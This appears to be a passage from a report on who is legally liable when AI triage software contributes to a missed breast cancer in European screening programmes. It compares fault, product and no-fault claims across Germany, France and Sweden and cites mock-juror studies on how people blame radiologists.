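The parties that support von der Leyen disagree about bringing it back. In a debate on 22 October 2026, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wants AI companies to be liable like other manufacturers, including for harm during testing. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

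Recent incidents in which AI agents caused harm, some during testing, have intensified the debate, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). The Socialist MEP Brando Benifei told the programme that it is difficult to assign responsibility among the companies that build and use a system.

Kokalari's reply doesn't help a patient much, because the AI Act fines companies and does not compensate people. The withdrawn directive would have done little for most women in screening either. It excluded harm from human decisions in which AI had only given advice, because its drafters thought such cases were no harder to prove than ordinary ones. This exclusion probably covered every workflow in which a radiologist makes the final decision.

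The new presumptions help a woman who sues the manufacturer, but they don't help her prove that a hospital chose a bad cut-off or failed to notice that the AI's scores had shifted.

### A low score, one reader and an interval cancer

Suppose that the software gives a mammogram a score of 4, one radiologist clears it, and doctors find a tumour fourteen months later.

To win compensation from the radiologist, the woman needs experts to testify that a competent reader would have recalled her. Most women in her position would fail, since only one of the Norwegian interval cancers that the software scored low was an obvious tumour. If her tumour was obvious, the low score would be a weak defence, because the radiologist was there to catch the software's mistakes.

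Single reading also weakens the radiologist's defence. In double reading, if a colleague independently cleared the same image, that is good evidence that a competent reader could miss the tumour. A radiologist reading alone after AI triage can cite only the software's score.

The woman could instead argue that the programme should not have relied on one reader. This would be a strong argument in Germany, where binding rules require two doctors. In Sweden or Denmark, the programme could answer that it followed its official workflow and cite MASAI. She would do better to look for a specific failure, such as giving low-scoring examinations to an inexperienced reader or never checking the cut-off on local images. Once the AI Act's duties for hospitals apply, breaching them could also be evidence of fault.

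One low score is weak evidence against the manufacturer. If experts can't see the tumour on the image either, the software was probably as safe as anyone could expect. If the tumour is easy to see, the presumption for complex cases may help the patient, because she would need to show only that a defect was likely. Evidence that scores fell across the programme after an update would be stronger still.

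The manufacturer might then argue that a higher score would have changed nothing, because most of the software's warnings in PRAIM did not lead to a recall and a warning here probably wouldn't have either. That wouldn't settle the matter, because the software's mistake also left her without a second reader.

### A correct warning that the radiologist dismissed

Now suppose that the software marks the tumour and gives the examination its top score, but the radiologist decides that the mark is harmless.

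A product claim would almost certainly fail, because the software worked as intended. The woman could argue that it raised so many false alarms that readers learned to ignore it, as they did with older computer-aided detection, but she would have to show that this product fell well short of what people could expect.

Her claim against the radiologist or hospital is stronger, because the warning shows that someone had reason to look again. It doesn't prove negligence, because most warnings are false. But a radiologist needs a good reason to dismiss the software's highest warning, since more than a quarter of those in MASAI's first analysis were correct. Radiologists in MASAI were instructed to recall women with this warning unless it was obviously a false alarm. A radiologist who ignored a similar instruction without recording why would be in a weak position.

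In Germany, liability depends largely on how the court classifies the mistake. Courts treat a doctor's misinterpretation of an image as an error only if the interpretation was indefensible. They are stricter with doctors who fail to order a test that the findings called for, and in some of these cases the doctor has to prove that the omission did no harm. In 2020 the Federal Court of Justice took the stricter approach in the case of a screening participant whose inverted nipple had not led to further tests. A woman whose cancer was missed despite an AI warning could argue that the warning also called for further tests, while the radiologist could reply that this was an ordinary misreading. German courts have not yet settled this question.

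A French court would first decide whether the dismissal was a fault and, if so, compensate the woman for the chance she lost. In Sweden, compensation would depend on whether an experienced specialist would have recalled her, and she would not need to accuse the radiologist of wrongdoing.

### A mammogram that nobody read

If software clears a woman and no doctor sees her mammogram, there is no doctor's reading for an expert to criticise. A fault claim would have to concern the programme's decision to use the software this way or its monitoring of the results. In Germany, where the rules require two doctors to read each mammogram, the decision to use the software this way would itself be the fault. A programme that lacked the legal basis required by the GDPR could also owe compensation under that law.

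If national law allowed AI to read mammograms without a radiologist and the programme had followed that law carefully, a woman whose cancer was missed would probably have no claim based on fault, even if any radiologist would have seen the tumour. The large Norwegian study suggests that AI would occasionally miss such tumours.

The product claim is strongest here because the software's output is the decision and no radiologist reviews it. The manufacturer would argue that its product misses fewer cancers overall than two radiologists do. The woman would answer that the public is entitled to expect software that replaces doctors to find a tumour that almost any doctor would see. Both positions are reasonable, and the directive does not settle whether courts should judge the software by its average performance or by the kind of mistake it made.

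The manufacturer's liability also depends on the use it certified. If a hospital let the software clear women without a radiologist when the instructions required one, the hospital would be the more obvious defendant. If it had also substantially modified the software to do this, it could be liable as a manufacturer.

### How mock jurors assign blame

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published an experiment on this in NEJM AI in 2025. They asked 1,334 American adults to read different versions of a story about a patient suing a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or a cancer, and to decide whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives approximate results for the brain bleed.

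| What the participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |
| The AI found the bleed, but half of its alarms are false | 49% |

In the cancer case, a correct AI warning also raised the share of participants who sided with the patient, from about two thirds to nearly four fifths. Telling them the software's error rate made less difference there. Only about 130 participants read each version, so gaps of less than ten percentage points could be chance.

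Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer had found something similar in 2021, when they asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor's choice of drug dose. Participants judged doctors who followed AI advice to give standard care more favourably than those who rejected it. In both experiments, participants judged doctors more harshly for disagreeing with an AI system that proved to be right.

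The experiments come from the United States, where lay juries decide malpractice cases. In Germany and France, professional judges decide them with the help of medical experts, who should know how often the software raises false alarms. But hindsight affects experts too, and radiologists may act on what they fear a court will think. A radiologist afraid of ignoring a warning can recall every woman the software flags, but this leads to many more false positives.

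### Does the doctor take the blame for the software?

A common objection to keeping a clinician in charge is that the clinician is then blamed for errors that nobody could realistically have caught. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The experiments with wrong AI advice make this a serious concern. In the British test by Taib and colleagues, experienced readers missed many cancers that the software had failed to mark, although they had found those same cancers when reading alone.

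In principle, fault liability already protects the radiologist. A radiologist who misses a tumour is not negligent if most competent readers would also have missed it because the software had not marked it. But the patient then gets no compensation from the radiologist, and none from the manufacturer unless the software was defective. She can therefore bear the loss even when the law works as intended.

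Hospital liability answers part of the objection. Hospitals choose the software, the workload and the reading rule, so they can do more to prevent a miss than one tired reader can. In France, a patient normally claims against the public hospital rather than the doctor it employs. In Germany, the hospital is liable for its staff's mistakes, although patients can also sue the doctor. Hospital liability helps with AI only if courts are willing to find fault in how the hospital organised the reading, even when each radiologist behaved reasonably.

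Radiologists rarely pay damages personally because they are insured. EU rules on cross-border care require every member state to have a system of liability insurance, or a similar guarantee, for medical treatment. But an insured doctor can still face an investigation and disciplinary proceedings, and in Germany a prosecutor can also charge a doctor with negligent injury. The law firm Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their insurance fits the new product rules.

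A hospital can also negotiate an indemnity, a contract in which the manufacturer promises to reimburse it for claims caused by the software. The indemnity can't reduce what either party owes the woman, and it is worth little if the manufacturer goes bankrupt. Snoeckx and colleagues want plain-language guidance on who is responsible when hospitals use AI, which would help small hospitals that negotiate with large suppliers.

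#### Compensation without blame

Sweden's system goes furthest towards separating compensation from blame. Care providers must carry patient insurance, and an injured patient applies to the insurer free of charge. The insurance covers wrong diagnoses and injuries caused by faulty medical equipment, so a woman does not have to know whether the software or the radiologist failed. The new directive does not affect such schemes, and it lets an insurer that takes over a patient's rights claim the money from the manufacturer.

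The name "no-fault" is slightly misleading, because the scheme does not pay for every missed cancer. If an experienced specialist would also have cleared the mammogram, the woman normally gets nothing for a wrong diagnosis. The same limit protects the radiologist in a fault claim, so when the software misled a competent reader, she could still be left without compensation unless she showed that the equipment was faulty.

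Denmark and Norway have similar schemes. Programmes in Sweden, Denmark and Norway have also gone furthest in replacing second readings with AI or testing it in trials. The schemes may make radiologists less afraid of single reading, but there are other explanations, including the freedom Swedish and Danish regions have to organise reading.

A country could go further and pay every woman whose cancer the software missed and a radiologist would have found, though this would be expensive. If software cleared 60,000 women a year without a reader, it would miss about nine such cancers and save about 1,300 hours of reading. At an assumed €150 an hour, that time is worth €195,000, so two awards of €100,000 would use up the saving. The programme would also have trouble identifying the nine women, because experts would have to distinguish them from about 53 others with interval cancers that two radiologists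 would also have missed.
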